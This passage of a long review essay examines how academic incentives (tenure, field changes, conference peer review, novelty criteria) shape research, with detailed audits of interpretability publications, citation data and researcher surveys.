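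Publication rates rose steeply before tenure and typically peaked the year before it. They then stayed high in laboratory sciences such as biology and chemistry, but fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science. This change in trend followed the date of tenure, whether people got it six or fourteen years after their doctorate. Graduates of similar programmes who went to Europe or to US government laboratories showed no such change. The pattern is hard to explain unless people respond to the tenure decision, at least in how much they publish.

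The evidence that tenure changes what people publish is weaker. Tripodi and colleagues called a paper novel if it drew on an unusual combination of earlier work. The share of novel papers rose over the period, and a person's most novel paper tended to come after tenure. But Tripodi and colleagues found no obvious sharp break in novelty at the tenure date, and they describe the link as a correlation. Growing experience could also produce a gradual rise.

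About two-thirds of the faculty took up at least one new topic in the five years after tenure, and about a third abandoned an old one. Almost everyone kept at least one old topic. Among the roughly 5,000 who took up a new topic, post-tenure papers on new topics were more often highly cited than those on old topics, perhaps because there was less left to discover in the old ones. This comparison leaves out anyone who tried a new topic but published nothing on it.

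Researchers published more papers in the most-cited 5% of their subfield before tenure than after it, both in absolute numbers and as a share of their output. Because career pressure is greatest before tenure, this result is a problem for the view that such pressure slows science. Bhattacharya and Packalen would reply that papers in crowded areas get more citations, and that those areas are where they expect pressure to push researchers.

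Pressure can also lead people to take risks. Bergstrom told Musser that he used to advise graduate students to play it safe, until one replied that the odds of getting an academic job were now so poor that it made sense to take risks. The student with four years had the same reason to take risks once the committee raised its standard for ordinary papers.

### The cost of changing fields

People who want to open a new direction may have to leave the area they know. Musser reports that Hill, Yin, Wang and colleagues examined 26 million papers and found that citations fell as researchers moved further from their earlier work. Just over 7% of papers by people who stayed in their home discipline were among the most-cited 5%, compared with about 2% of papers by people who moved away from it. The gap was even wider for the most-cited 1% and 0.1%, and it has grown over the decades.

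Younger and older scientists faced the same penalty, so lost reputation doesn't seem to be the main cause. Newcomers' papers tended to cite combinations of work that were unusual in their new field, which suggests that the newcomers didn't know it well. Scientists who turned to COVID-19 research faced the penalty too, although they had an excellent reason to move.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found a penalty for changing discipline even in admissions to doctoral programmes, before applicants have much of a reputation to lose. The penalty was about three-quarters smaller for applicants recommended by someone who publishes in the target discipline, though the evidence for this is only suggestive. Students who changed discipline and enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce work of exceptional impact.

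These findings are evidence against the idea that moving away from familiar work is risky but brings great success when it works. People who changed fields were even rarer at the top of the citation ranking than just below it. The evolutionary biologist Brandon Ogbunu told Musser that foundational work comes from people who change fields, and named Schrödinger's *What Is Life?* and Darwin's *The Origin of Species*, but two books chosen for their success are weaker evidence than data on 26 million papers. However, changing fields is different from doing foundational work, since a researcher can open a new direction within their own field.

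*Evaluating interdisciplinary research* found modest associations between a paper's interdisciplinarity and how journals and reviewers treated it. Whether interdisciplinary papers fared better or worse depended on whether they combined topics or bodies of earlier knowledge, and on how well the topics matched that knowledge. Journals that called themselves interdisciplinary gave both kinds of paper higher evaluations, so editors seem able to change how reviewers treat such work.

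### Late citations and a disputed decline

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) examined research articles from 2001 across all disciplines in the Web of Science, a citation database. They called a paper novel if its reference list paired journals that no earlier paper had paired, and more novel if the journals were far apart. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to eventually be among the most-cited 1%, but less likely to be there in the first few years. They also tended to appear in journals with a lower impact factor than expected, and their citation counts varied more. A hiring committee that looks at recent citations and journal names would therefore undervalue some papers that later become highly cited.

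This seems to conflict with the pivot penalty, but Wang, Veugelers and Stephan looked for combinations that were new to science, while Hill and colleagues looked for work that was new to its authors. Someone who knows a field well can produce a combination new to science without taking up work that is new to them, and that may be the most promising place to look for foundational work.

The best-known evidence that science as a whole has become less adventurous comes from Park, Leahey and Funk, who published their study in *Nature* in 2023. They used a measure called the CD index, which checks whether later papers cite a paper alone or together with the work it built on. Let $F$ be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, $B$ the number that cite both, and $R$ the number that cite only its references. Then

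$$CD = \frac{F - B}{F + B + R}.$$

A paper scores 1 if later papers cite it and none of its predecessors, and −1 if every paper that cites it also cites them. Park and colleagues found that the average score of papers fell sharply between 1945 and 2010, and found a similar fall for patents.

Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that much of the fall comes from faulty records. Suppose 100 later papers cite a paper, 60 of them also cite its references, and another 140 cite only its references. The paper's score is $(40 - 60)/240$, or about −0.08. If the database has lost the paper's reference list, $B$ and $R$ become zero, all 100 papers count towards $F$, and the score rises to 1. Such records are more common among older papers, so better record-keeping looks like a decline in disruption. Holst and colleagues reported that most of the decline disappears when these records are removed. Park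 and colleagues dispute this and maintain that the decline is real.

Even if the decline is real, its cause is unclear. Good ideas may have become harder to find, or authors may cite more earlier work than they used to. The Howard Hughes and tenure studies are better evidence about incentives because they follow people whose rewards differed or changed.

### Two committees for the same papers

Much machine learning research first appears at conferences, where volunteers review thousands of papers against a deadline. NeurIPS, one of the largest, has twice sent a sample of submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment as programme chairs, analysed it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer and colleagues reported the larger 2021 repeat in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

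| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Both rejected | 101 | 580 |
| Share with split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share expected if both had chosen at random | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Chance of acceptance if the other committee accepted | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Chance of acceptance if the other committee rejected | 17.6% | 14.9% |

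The random figures assume that each committee accepted the same number of papers but chose them at random. The real committees disagreed on only about a third fewer papers than random choice would have produced. If NeurIPS had sent all its papers to new reviewers, about half of the accepted papers would have been different ones.

A crude model fits both years almost exactly. In this model, about half the papers are certain to be rejected, each of the others has a 50% chance with each committee, and none are certain to get in. For 2021, with 46% of papers in the 50% group, the model predicts that the committees disagree on 23% of papers and both accept about 101. Other divisions fit equally well, including one in which 5% of papers are certain to get in, 44% are certain to be rejected and the rest have a 35% chance. The results of the two experiments don't distinguish between these two divisions,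 but both include a large middle group whose acceptance depends heavily on chance.

Cortes and Lawrence traced the inconsistency to the reviewers' opinions. After correcting for how generous or harsh each reviewer generally was, they estimated that about half of the variation in scores came from qualities that reviewers agreed on and half from individual reviewers' opinions of particular papers. They gave novelty as an example of a subjective criterion and rigour as a more objective one.

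Cortes and Lawrence also checked whether the scores predicted influence seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between score and citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones. Part of the difference may be statistical, since accepted papers all have fairly high scores and a narrow range makes a correlation harder to see. Even so, the scores of accepted papers give a committee little help in choosing the most influential work to reward.

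Randomness in peer review favours having many papers, though it doesn't in itself favour incremental ones. Suppose every paper a student finishes lands in the coin-toss group. The chance that a conference rejects them all is 0.4% with eight papers and 25% with two. Resubmission helps, because only one paper in eight would be rejected three times in a row, but each round takes months that a student may not have. Cortes and Lawrence suggest relying less on publications at top conferences when judging individual researchers, which would weaken the incentive to produce many papers.

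Making reviewers agree more often could also do harm. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that judged papers by counting references would agree perfectly and still choose badly, and that some variation may stop reviewers from consistently rejecting a particular type of paper. A paper with a strange new idea that most reviewers dislike has a better chance of acceptance if the outcome depends partly on who reads it.

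In *The Review Lottery*, a preprint, independent researcher Huang (2026) tried to measure the same randomness without duplicating reviews. Huang used public scores from ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, to estimate how much reviewers agree, then simulated pairs of committees. The estimated rate of split decisions was 20–25% from 2017 to 2025, with no robust upward trend even though submissions grew from 489 to 11,663. The method somewhat understated disagreement at NeurIPS in 2021 with the usual number of reviewers, so the true rate at ICLR may be higher.

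Huang's model also estimates the effect of disagreement among reviewers. Among 28,476 ICLR papers, those with more widely spread scores were slightly less likely to be accepted than others with the same average. But the effect was tiny, as a one-point increase in the standard deviation of a paper's scores reduced its chances only about as much as a 0.04-point drop in its average score. So if ICLR penalises unusual papers, it does so almost entirely through lower scores rather than through reviewer disagreement.

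### What venues ask reviewers to look for

*Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2024) reproduces the 2014 NeurIPS review form, which listed originality beside quality, clarity and significance. The form's lowest score was for papers that were "Trivial or wrong or known". A careful replication that confirmed a published result could count as "known".

More recent reviewer instructions from the three large general conferences define originality more broadly. In 2025, NeurIPS, which received more than 21,000 submissions, told reviewers that originality need not mean an entirely new method and that new insight into existing methods was just as valuable. ICML, which received about 12,000 submissions that year, told reviewers that originality could come from a creative combination of existing ideas or from a real-world application. ICLR asked for new knowledge of value to the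 community but did not require results that beat the best existing ones.

The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) judges papers on whether convincing evidence supports their claims and whether some of its readers would be interested in the findings. Its acceptance criteria explicitly do not require methods to be novel.

The official rules at these venues leave room for replications and careful studies of old methods, but reviewers may not apply them that way. The NeurIPS experiments measured whether reviewers agreed with each other and did not compare outcomes for foundational, incremental and replication papers. An experiment could make that comparison by sending the same papers to reviewers with different instructions about originality.

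### Too much novelty and too little

Some researchers in neighbouring areas of computing complain that venues value novelty too much. *From Papers to Progress* draws on a survey of 280 software engineering researchers, more than half of whom had at least ten years' experience. One respondent wrote that the field was reluctant to accept replications, and another called replications "thankless volunteer work". A third said reviewers had rejected fully developed studies because the idea had already appeared at a workshop. The respondents chose to take part, so their answers are evidence that some experienced researchers hold this view, but not that most do.

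Language identification, the task of detecting which language a text is in, is a more concrete example. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* describes a sentence that is 100 times more likely under a model of a rare language than under a model of English. If 40% of all text is English and one text in a million is in the rare language, a standard classifier still rates English as 4,000 times more probable. In an online group where half the messages are in the rare language, the same calculation makes the rare language 100 times more probable.

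The repair mostly involves giving an old method information about where the text came from. That can be hard in practice, because public datasets usually omit this information and many current tools can't easily use it. Even so, the work offers little to a reviewer looking for a new architecture. The paper also notes that major language technology conferences have used "Excitement" as an acceptance criterion, which favors possible breakthroughs over papers that are merely sound.

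In *How should novelty be valued in science?*, the biologist Barak Cohen makes a similar complaint about molecular biology, and his account suggests how both that complaint and the one about timid reviewers can be true. Funders in that field ask applicants to list what is new in their proposals, and they also want evidence that the work is feasible. Cohen thinks researchers trying to satisfy both demands have stretched "novelty" to cover anything from a familiar effect in a new system to a hypothesis without precedent.

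A scoring rule with invented numbers illustrates the result. Suppose a reviewer gives up to five points for originality and up to five for convincing evidence, and a paper needs seven to be accepted. A thorough replication of attribution methods scores zero and five. A sparse autoencoder with a new penalty term and a decent benchmark result scores three and four. An essay that proposes a new object of study and supports it with a few examples scores five and one. Only the sparse autoencoder paper is accepted. Researchers can then correctly complain that reviewers cared too much about novelty when they rejected the replication and were afraid of it when they rejected the essay.

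The two complaints need different remedies, because a reform that helps groundwork can do nothing for foundational work, and vice versa. A venue that drops originality as a criterion and asks only for convincing evidence, as TMLR roughly does, would accept the replication but still reject the essay unless its claims were narrowed. Giving originality more weight may get the essay accepted, but it would lower the replication's chances.

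Cohen would replace novelty with predictive power. He also warns that a strong reward for novelty could spread researchers so thinly that no approach has enough people to develop it, which is Kitcher's problem of critical mass. Predictive power would suit circuit analysis well but an early proposal less well, because researchers may not yet know what the proposal predicts.

### How far the evidence applies to interpretability

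The NeurIPS results apply most directly, because interpretability researchers submit to the same conferences. The reported results don't separate out interpretability papers. Reviewers could disagree more about these papers than about the average submission, since a lack of shared standards for a good explanation leaves more room for personal opinion, but this is a guess.

The Howard Hughes result supports the expectation that interpretability researchers would explore more if they were penalized less for early failure, but the size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. The investigators were already successful, and they typically led groups of 10 to 25 people in a field where experiments are slow. A doctoral student who can test an idea on an open model in a week may not need five years of security to take a risk, just a supervisor who doesn't mind a month without results.

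Tenure matters less for the many interpretability researchers who work outside universities. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, wrote some of the leading papers on sparse autoencoders. Their employers can reward and redirect them in other ways, which studies of faculty careers don't cover.

The pivot penalty is hardest to apply to a young field. Hill and colleagues found that newcomers do badly partly because they don't know the established literature, and that disadvantage should be smaller when there is little literature to know. The first people to work on a new topic have also all come from other topics. As the field matures, newcomers may start to face the usual penalty.

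Incremental papers can score well on Bhattacharya and Packalen's edge factor, and the same would be true of novelty measures that rely on unusual combinations of references. The tenth paper on sparse autoencoders for language models might look as novel as the first if it cited the same papers.

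## Counts of interpretability papers, citation data and surveys of researchers

Few if any of the people in the studies of grants and tenure worked on interpretability. Most of the evidence on that field consists of paper counts, citation records and questionnaires. It shows fairly well what researchers publish, how they test it and who cites it, but reveals much less about why they chose the work.

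### What authors claimed in 617 papers

Moshkovitz and colleagues, who want the field to put groundwork ahead of new methods, first checked what it publishes. They took two recent editions each of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, from 2023 to 2025, and kept papers whose abstracts contained "explainability", "explainable", "interpretability" or "interpretable". A language model then judged whether each paper mainly claimed to study the explainability of machine learning models. That left 617 papers, and Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 20 yes-or-no questions about them. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked only about what authors claimed, because they didn't trust a language model to judge whether the claims were true.

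| What the authors claimed | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A new method as the main contribution | 77% |
| Experiments that show a concrete downstream impact | 76% |
| A comparison with existing methods | 74% |
| Tests of whether explanations are faithful to the model | 56% |
| Mathematical theory as the main subject | 20% |
| A new evaluation metric | 17% |
| A formal definition of interpretability or explainability | 11% |
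| A user study | 11% |

To check the language model, Moshkovitz and colleagues picked 25 of its answers at random and answered the same questions by hand. Their answers matched the model's in 22 cases (88%). With a sample that small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 96%, and 25 checks spread over 20 questions are too few to show which questions the model handled badly.

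Errors matter most for the rare answers. A model that was wrong 12% of the time on every question would label 12% of papers as having user studies even if none had one. The model labeled only 11% that way, so its error rate on this question must have been lower, but it isn't known by how much. The figure for new methods is more reliable. If the model was wrong 12% of the time in both directions, the true share would be about 86%, and new methods would dominate with or without that correction.

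The share of new methods was also stable, between 75% and 80% at all six conferences. Moshkovitz and colleagues repeated the count on 2025 papers from CVPR, a computer vision conference, and ACL, a conference on language processing, and found shares of 77% at CVPR and 66% at ACL. They report analysing 79 papers from CVPR and 108 from ACL, but nearly all their percentages fit totals of 26 and 56, so the samples may be smaller than reported.

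It's harder to say whether 77% is a lot, because Moshkovitz and colleagues didn't collect the same data on other branches of machine learning, where new methods may be just as common. Orgad and colleagues give a reason why the same share could do more harm in interpretability. They argue that in most of machine learning a new method has to show gains on an established benchmark, whereas interpretability lacks clear signals of success. Three-quarters of the papers did claim a comparison with existing methods, but authors who choose their own measure can usually find one on which their method does better.

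The wording of the question explains most of the apparent conflict between the 76% figure for downstream impact and Moshkovitz and colleagues' complaint that explanations rarely influence real workflows. Debugging a model or finding a spurious correlation in an experiment counted as impact, and authors can do both without anyone outside the laboratory using the method.

The papers also cover a wider range of work than the criticism, which Moshkovitz and colleagues direct mainly at methods that explain a model after training. The language model classified about a quarter of the papers as primarily about such explanations and half as primarily about models that are interpretable by design. The 77% therefore reflects how common new methods are across the whole field, including many that the criticism wasn't aimed at.

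### How often researchers test explanations on people

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) relied on human readers for an earlier review, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. They searched the titles of papers from twelve large computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 for words such as "explain" and "interpretable", and found 606 papers. Removing workshop papers, tutorials and irrelevant work left 361, of which 312 introduced a method for explaining a model. The other 49, only 14% of the total, applied or evaluated existing methods, but their number rose substantially in 2019 and again in 2020.

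A third of the 312 papers offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked convincing. Quantitative tests appeared in 58% and user studies in 22%. Fewer than a quarter of the user studies involved experts in the relevant field, so only about one paper in twenty tested its explanations on people who might need them. Over the period, the share with only anecdotal evidence fell and the share with quantitative tests rose slightly, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

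The share of papers that report user studies depends heavily on how the papers were found, so the difference between Nauta and colleagues' 22% and the later 11% may not mean that user studies have halved. For a third count, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a title or abstract that mentioned some kind of human evaluation. The team read these, dropped 16 as off topic, and found that 128 reported a study with people.

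| Papers counted | Number | Share with a study of people |
|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues: on-topic papers that mention human evaluation | 237 | 54% |
| Nauta and colleagues: papers that introduce a method, 2014–2020 | 312 | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues: machine learning conferences, 2023–2025 | 617 | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues: all papers found | 18,254 | 0.7% |

The 0.7% figure is almost certainly far too low. An abstract counted only if it contained "human" or "user" shortly before a word such as "evaluation", "test", "feedback" or "interview". The list didn't include "study", so an abstract that mentioned only a "user study" would not count. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold undercount would put the rate at just 7%. But Nauta and colleagues, who read the papers themselves, found a rate about 30 times as high.

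The difference between 22% and 11% may reflect the choice of conferences rather than a decline, since user studies may be rarer at the three general machine learning conferences. Nauta and colleagues included conferences on vision, language, the web and search, and in the 2025 check by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 19% of CVPR papers and 20% of ACL papers had user studies. In all the counts, most papers at large conferences have no user study.

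That isn't always a fault. Nauta and colleagues collect arguments that user studies favour simple explanations that match people's expectations over ones that describe the network better. In their example, a bad classifier tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A saliency map that highlights the snow looks wrong to anyone who expects it to highlight the animal, even though it correctly explains what the classifier does.

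Nauta and colleagues therefore distinguish twelve properties of a good explanation. Correctness means being true of the model, and coherence means fitting what people already believe. The snow map is correct but not coherent. Most papers with quantitative tests measured only one or two of the twelve properties. Seventy-three measured exactly one, often coherence. Researchers were testing their methods more often, but many of the tests could have rewarded explanations for matching people's expectations, so more testing did not necessarily mean more foundational work.

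### Why users chose their methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed people who had used interpretability methods in a project. They received 43 responses and excluded nine from people who had used only models that are interpretable by design. About 71% of the remaining 34 respondents worked in universities and 18% in industry, so the results reflect academic users more than industry users. Each respondent accounts for about three percentage points.

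Respondents could give several reasons for their choice of method. Eighteen said it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 said it was popular, and 10 said it had rigorous research behind it. Of the nine people left out of the main results, six cited rigorous research. That group is tiny, but its answers suggest that some people who want an interpretable model may not choose a method for its popularity.

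The users' methods also differed from those studied in recent papers. Twenty-four of the 34 users had used feature attribution, naming 16 techniques for it, and only four had used mechanistic interpretability. Of the 617 papers, 31% were mainly about concept-based explanations (a category that includes sparse autoencoders), 19% about mechanistic interpretability, and 18% about feature attribution. Users may be a few years behind the research, as they often are. Or the newer research may address questions that few users have, which would not be a flaw in work done for scientific understanding.

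Most respondents were satisfied. Twenty-six said the method had helped them moderately or significantly, and only one said it hadn't helped at all. Yet 15 said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight hadn't checked whether theirs were correct. Five of those eight expected the explanations to be correct because they matched what they already thought. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to answer, and cite earlier research in which some data scientists were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

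These answers help explain how a weak method can survive. If users choose by popularity and can't tell a good explanation from a bad one, a method released early with a tidy software package could stay in use long after someone has shown that it fails. The answers also suggest that documentation strongly affects which research gets used, though conferences may give it little credit. But the survey only asked people why they had picked an existing tool. The complaint about incentives depends on why researchers pick their projects, which the survey didn't cover.

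### Who cites interpretability research

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, asked whether the rest of natural language processing uses interpretability research. They studied the broad category of "interpretability and analysis", which covers all work that aims at a deeper understanding of how language systems behave or what happens inside them, including both circuit analysis and studies of where a model fails.

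Mosbach and colleagues began with 9,248 papers published between 2018 and 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading natural language processing conferences. They then added every paper that cited these or was cited by them, as recorded by the search service Semantic Scholar. The resulting graph had 185,384 papers joined by 786,376 citations. Both conferences have had a track for interpretability and analysis since 2020, so researchers had often already declared the area of their conference papers. For papers from elsewhere, Mosbach and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the area from the title and abstract.

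Average citation counts mislead because a few famous papers collect most of the citations. Mosbach and colleagues instead used the citation success index, which is the chance that a random paper from one area has more citations than a random paper from another area published in the same year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three interpretability papers have 2, 5 and 300 citations and three translation papers have 4, 6 and 7. The interpretability papers average about 102 citations and the translation papers about 6. But the interpretability paper has more citations in only four of the nine possible pairings, so the index for interpretability is 44%, and it would still be 44% if the top paper had 8 citations instead of 300.

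For real papers from 2023, the index against machine translation was 57.1%, a modest lead, since the interpretability paper failed to win 43% of the time. Interpretability did about as well or better against most other areas, and only papers on ethics and on large language models had the advantage over it that year.

Among conference papers whose area was known, 63% of the 2,283 citations to interpretability papers came from papers in other areas. Interpretability ranks roughly in the middle of the areas on this measure. Interpretability papers received 11.2% of the references in papers on large language models, but only 1.3% of those in papers on sentiment analysis.

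The figures for the whole graph are less reliable. Mosbach and colleagues compared their classifier with hand labels for 556 papers, and it was right about 488. Its precision was 1.0, so essentially all 68 mistakes were interpretability papers assigned to other areas, and it found only 42% of the interpretability papers in the set. Mosbach and colleagues call the resulting estimates conservative. That is true for the number of interpretability papers, but the estimate of citations from outside the field can be too high, because a citation from a misclassified interpretability paper is counted as coming from another area. The 63% figure doesn't have this problem, since it relies on the areas in which authors had submitted their papers.

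### What the most influential papers took from it

Papers can be cited merely out of courtesy, so two members of the team also read the titles and abstracts of 585 papers and recorded their themes. These were 29 papers that survey respondents had named as influences, the 50 most cited papers inside interpretability, the 50 most cited outside it, and 456 papers from outside the field that drew heavily on one of the ten most cited interpretability papers. Mosbach and colleagues counted a paper as drawing heavily on another if Semantic Scholar labelled the citation "highly influential".

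More than a third of the 456 papers proposed new methods. Some proposed better ways to include worked examples in prompts, citing an earlier analysis of why a few such examples improve language models' performance. Others introduced methods for reducing bias after earlier papers had supplied datasets for measuring stereotypes. This is fairly strong evidence that interpretability research sometimes helps people build things. However, some of the helpful papers were analyses or test sets rather than new techniques for looking inside a network, and the category is broad enough to count them all as interpretability.

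However, of the 50 most cited papers outside the area, which included popular models and datasets, 28 were not highly influenced by any interpretability paper. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the most influential work outside the area acknowledges interpretability findings but probably isn't driven by them. Influential interpretability papers were also cited mostly as background, whereas the top outside papers were cited mostly because people used their methods.

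A defender of interpretability could point to the other 22, which were highly influenced by at least one interpretability paper. But Mosbach and colleagues don't report how many of the 50 papers were highly influenced by other research areas, so it is hard to judge whether 22 is high or low. If only ten had drawn heavily on machine translation research, for example, interpretability would look unusually useful by comparison. The "highly influenced" label is also a rough guide, since a paper's central idea can come from work it mentions only once.

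### What language researchers think is missing

Mosbach and colleagues surveyed 138 people between March and June 2024. Of these, 61% didn't work on interpretability and 41% were doctoral students. All but five considered interpretability research important. Among those who worked on other topics, 60% said it gave them research ideas and 65% said it had changed how they thought about what models can and can't do. Only nine people said it didn't affect their work.

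Most researchers surveyed by Mosbach and colleagues agreed that progress in language processing over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability findings, but not that it would have been impossible. People who worked on interpretability, or read a lot of it, rated its effect lower than people who didn't. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that insiders may judge the field more accurately, or that they may be judging the average paper while outsiders see only the best ones. Of the respondents, 31% thought interpretability unimportant for engineering large language models, while 72% thought it very important for work on bias and other effects on society.

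Mosbach and colleagues coded 42 answers to an optional question about what was missing. About ten respondents, a quarter of those who answered, named the lack of a big picture or a unified understanding, and one wanted less "focusing on interesting individual behaviors". This resembles the complaint that the field has too much incremental work. The next most common themes were usefulness in practice, improvements to models, and actionability, which are closer to the opposite complaint. These themes were coded separately and one answer could contain several, so the results don't show which camp is larger. A tenth of the answers mentioned a lack of agreement on reliable methods, which is a request for groundwork.

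Some respondents objected to judging interpretability by its effect on language processing. They valued it as science, and one wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me." Their view matters for the claim that the field progresses too slowly, because they would judge progress by what researchers have come to understand, which neither citations nor better models measure directly.

### Counts after 2023

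The citation graph starts from papers published up to 2023, and interpretability has changed a lot since then. It also omits part of the earlier work because, as Mosbach and colleagues note, much work on mechanistic interpretability appeared at machine learning conferences or as essays and blog posts, which were outside their starting set.

The later counts measure growth rather than influence. At ACL and EMNLP, the number of interpretability and analysis papers rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that mechanistic interpretability alone reached 100 papers across three venues in 2025, after growing 3.7-fold, and suggests that it could reach 300–500 a year by 2027. In the audit by Moshkovitz and colleagues, the share of papers mainly about mechanistic interpretability rose from one edition to the next at every conference,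 from 8% to 17% at ICML, from 18% to 23% at NeurIPS and from 20% to 30% at ICLR.

The totals are less certain than the trend. If the 3.7-fold growth happened in a single year, there were about 27 papers in 2024, but the percentages in the audit imply about 60 at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR that year. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains why these papers are hard to count. A search for "mechanistic interpretability" returns papers unrelated to neural networks, while adding "neural networks" excludes relevant work. Many researchers who study closely related topics may not know the term. In Web of Science, the search returned only 24 papers.

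Still, both counts point to rapid growth in a young direction, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that incentives keep researchers in old ones. Researchers moved quickly to new topics that looked promising. But joining a direction that somebody else started is a different decision from starting one. Bhattacharya and Packalen would expect researchers to rush into an area once an idea has begun to produce results, and most of the newcomers to fill in details.

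### Why these data can't settle the complaint

The count of new methods is the closest thing to direct evidence that interpretability favours incremental work, but it can't separate incremental from foundational papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked whether a paper's main contribution was a new method or an analysis of existing ones. The five examples from the start show that this is a different question from whether a paper is foundational or incremental.

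| Paper | New method as the main contribution? | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| *Zoom In* | Unclear | Foundational |
| Sanity checks for saliency maps | No | Groundwork |
| First sparse autoencoder papers | Yes | Foundational |
| TopK sparse autoencoder | Yes | Incremental |
| Probe for a planted backdoor | Probably not | Incremental |

The first sparse autoencoder papers and the TopK variant would both count as a "yes", while a new standard of evidence would count as a "no", as would a routine application of an old tool. *Zoom In* fits neither answer well, because it proposed something to study. The answers don't show how many of the 77% opened a new direction.

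Another of the 20 questions comes closer to separating foundational from incremental work. It asked whether a paper compared itself with existing methods or claimed a new approach "completely distinct from existing paradigms". The language model classified 74% of papers as making comparisons, but the other 26% aren't necessarily foundational. A paper can compare itself with older methods and still open a new direction, and a paper that does neither is also in the 26%.

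Citation counts have a different weakness, because researchers may cite a paper for being right, for being famous, or to show that it is wrong. A field in which everyone works on the same mistaken idea will still produce many citations. Citation counts can also undervalue a result that ends a line of research by settling its question, since few later papers may build on it.

The data are also weak evidence about motives. The 77% reflects both what researchers chose to write and what reviewers chose to accept, and new methods may also be easier to finish than definitions and user studies. Moshkovitz and colleagues mention cost and speed as a possible reason machine learning researchers run so few user studies. If that is the reason, a change in reviewers' taste might have little effect unless someone also paid for the studies.

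### A way to count foundational and incremental papers

A better count would have people read each paper and record separate facts before anyone attaches a label. Four questions would probably be enough:

1. What do the authors study, and had earlier interpretability papers studied it?
2. What do they ask about it, and had anyone asked that before?
3. What do they add: a method, an application, a definition, a test, a replication?
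4. How do they test the result, and against which baseline?

A paper is a candidate for foundational work if it gives a new answer to either of the first two questions. If both answers are old, the third question separates incremental work from groundwork. Coders should be able to give a paper more than one label and record which contribution takes up most of it. They would also need to choose the field and the date beforehand, because the labels depend on both.

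About five years later, different coders could assess which candidates had become foundational by reading a sample of the papers that cite each one. They would count how many unconnected groups had made the candidate's new object or question the subject of their own research, excluding papers that cite it only as background. A study of whether reviewers penalise bold work should use only the first set of labels, while a study of progress would need both sets.

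The coders shouldn't know the authors, the venue or the number of citations, and at least two people should label each paper. Raw agreement between them would be a poor check. If two people each call a random 5% of papers foundational, they will agree on 90.5% of papers by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the agreement they reach and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Coders who agreed on 92% of papers would look impressive, but their kappa would be only 0.16, far too low to support any conclusion about foundational work.

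To separate authors' choices from reviewers' choices, the sample must be large and include rejected papers. ICLR is the obvious place to start because its review scores are public. Suppose 5% of 600 submissions might propose something new, and reviewers accept nine of those 30. The acceptance rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 17% to 48%, which is too wide to rule out either a large penalty or a large advantage for such papers. Coders could build a larger sample by screening several thousand abstracts and closely reading only the papers that might propose something new, plus a random sample of the rest to check for any the screening missed.

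Even this would miss projects that nobody submitted. A student who gives up a foundational idea in the first month of a four-year degree leaves no paper to classify. To find such cases, someone would have to ask researchers which projects they had considered and dropped in the past year, and why, then compare the answers of those about to look for a job with the answers of those in secure jobs.

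## Histories of where new directions were published and who paid for them

Research directions that caught on are well documented, partly by the people who started them, whereas projects that researchers dropped left no papers. The circuits programme, which *Zoom In* introduced in 2020, is among the best documented. It began in an unusual online journal, moved to a company's website and depended little on conference review. That makes it a natural example for people who think conferences hold back new ideas, though other directions from the same years were published at ordinary conferences.

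### A journal for research that doesn't fit in a PDF

Distill was a machine learning journal that published interactive articles on the web from 2016 to 2021. Distill's *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid* set out the journal's aim of accepting interactive diagrams and unusually careful explanations as real publications. Researchers often got no credit for these unless they also wrote a conventional "proxy paper", which multiplied their work. Distill also offered $10,000 prizes for outstanding work in communicating and refining ideas.

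One of Distill's best-known articles, "Feature Visualization" (2017), by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, describes a way to find out what a neuron in an image classifier responds to. The method starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron, and adjusts the pixels to make the neuron fire more strongly. After many rounds, the noise becomes an image of what the neuron responds to. Such images suited Distill better than a results table would have.

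In 2020, Olah and colleagues used pictures like these as one of seven kinds of evidence that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. Images optimised to excite these neurons contained curves, and so did the photographs that excited them most. When the researchers rotated one of those photographs, the neuron gradually stopped firing and another, tuned to the next orientation, began to fire. They also worked out from the network's weights how it detected curves, set new weights by hand to do the same, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. None of this evidence was a benchmark result, and the researchers accepted that the neurons might still respond to something else on rare occasions.

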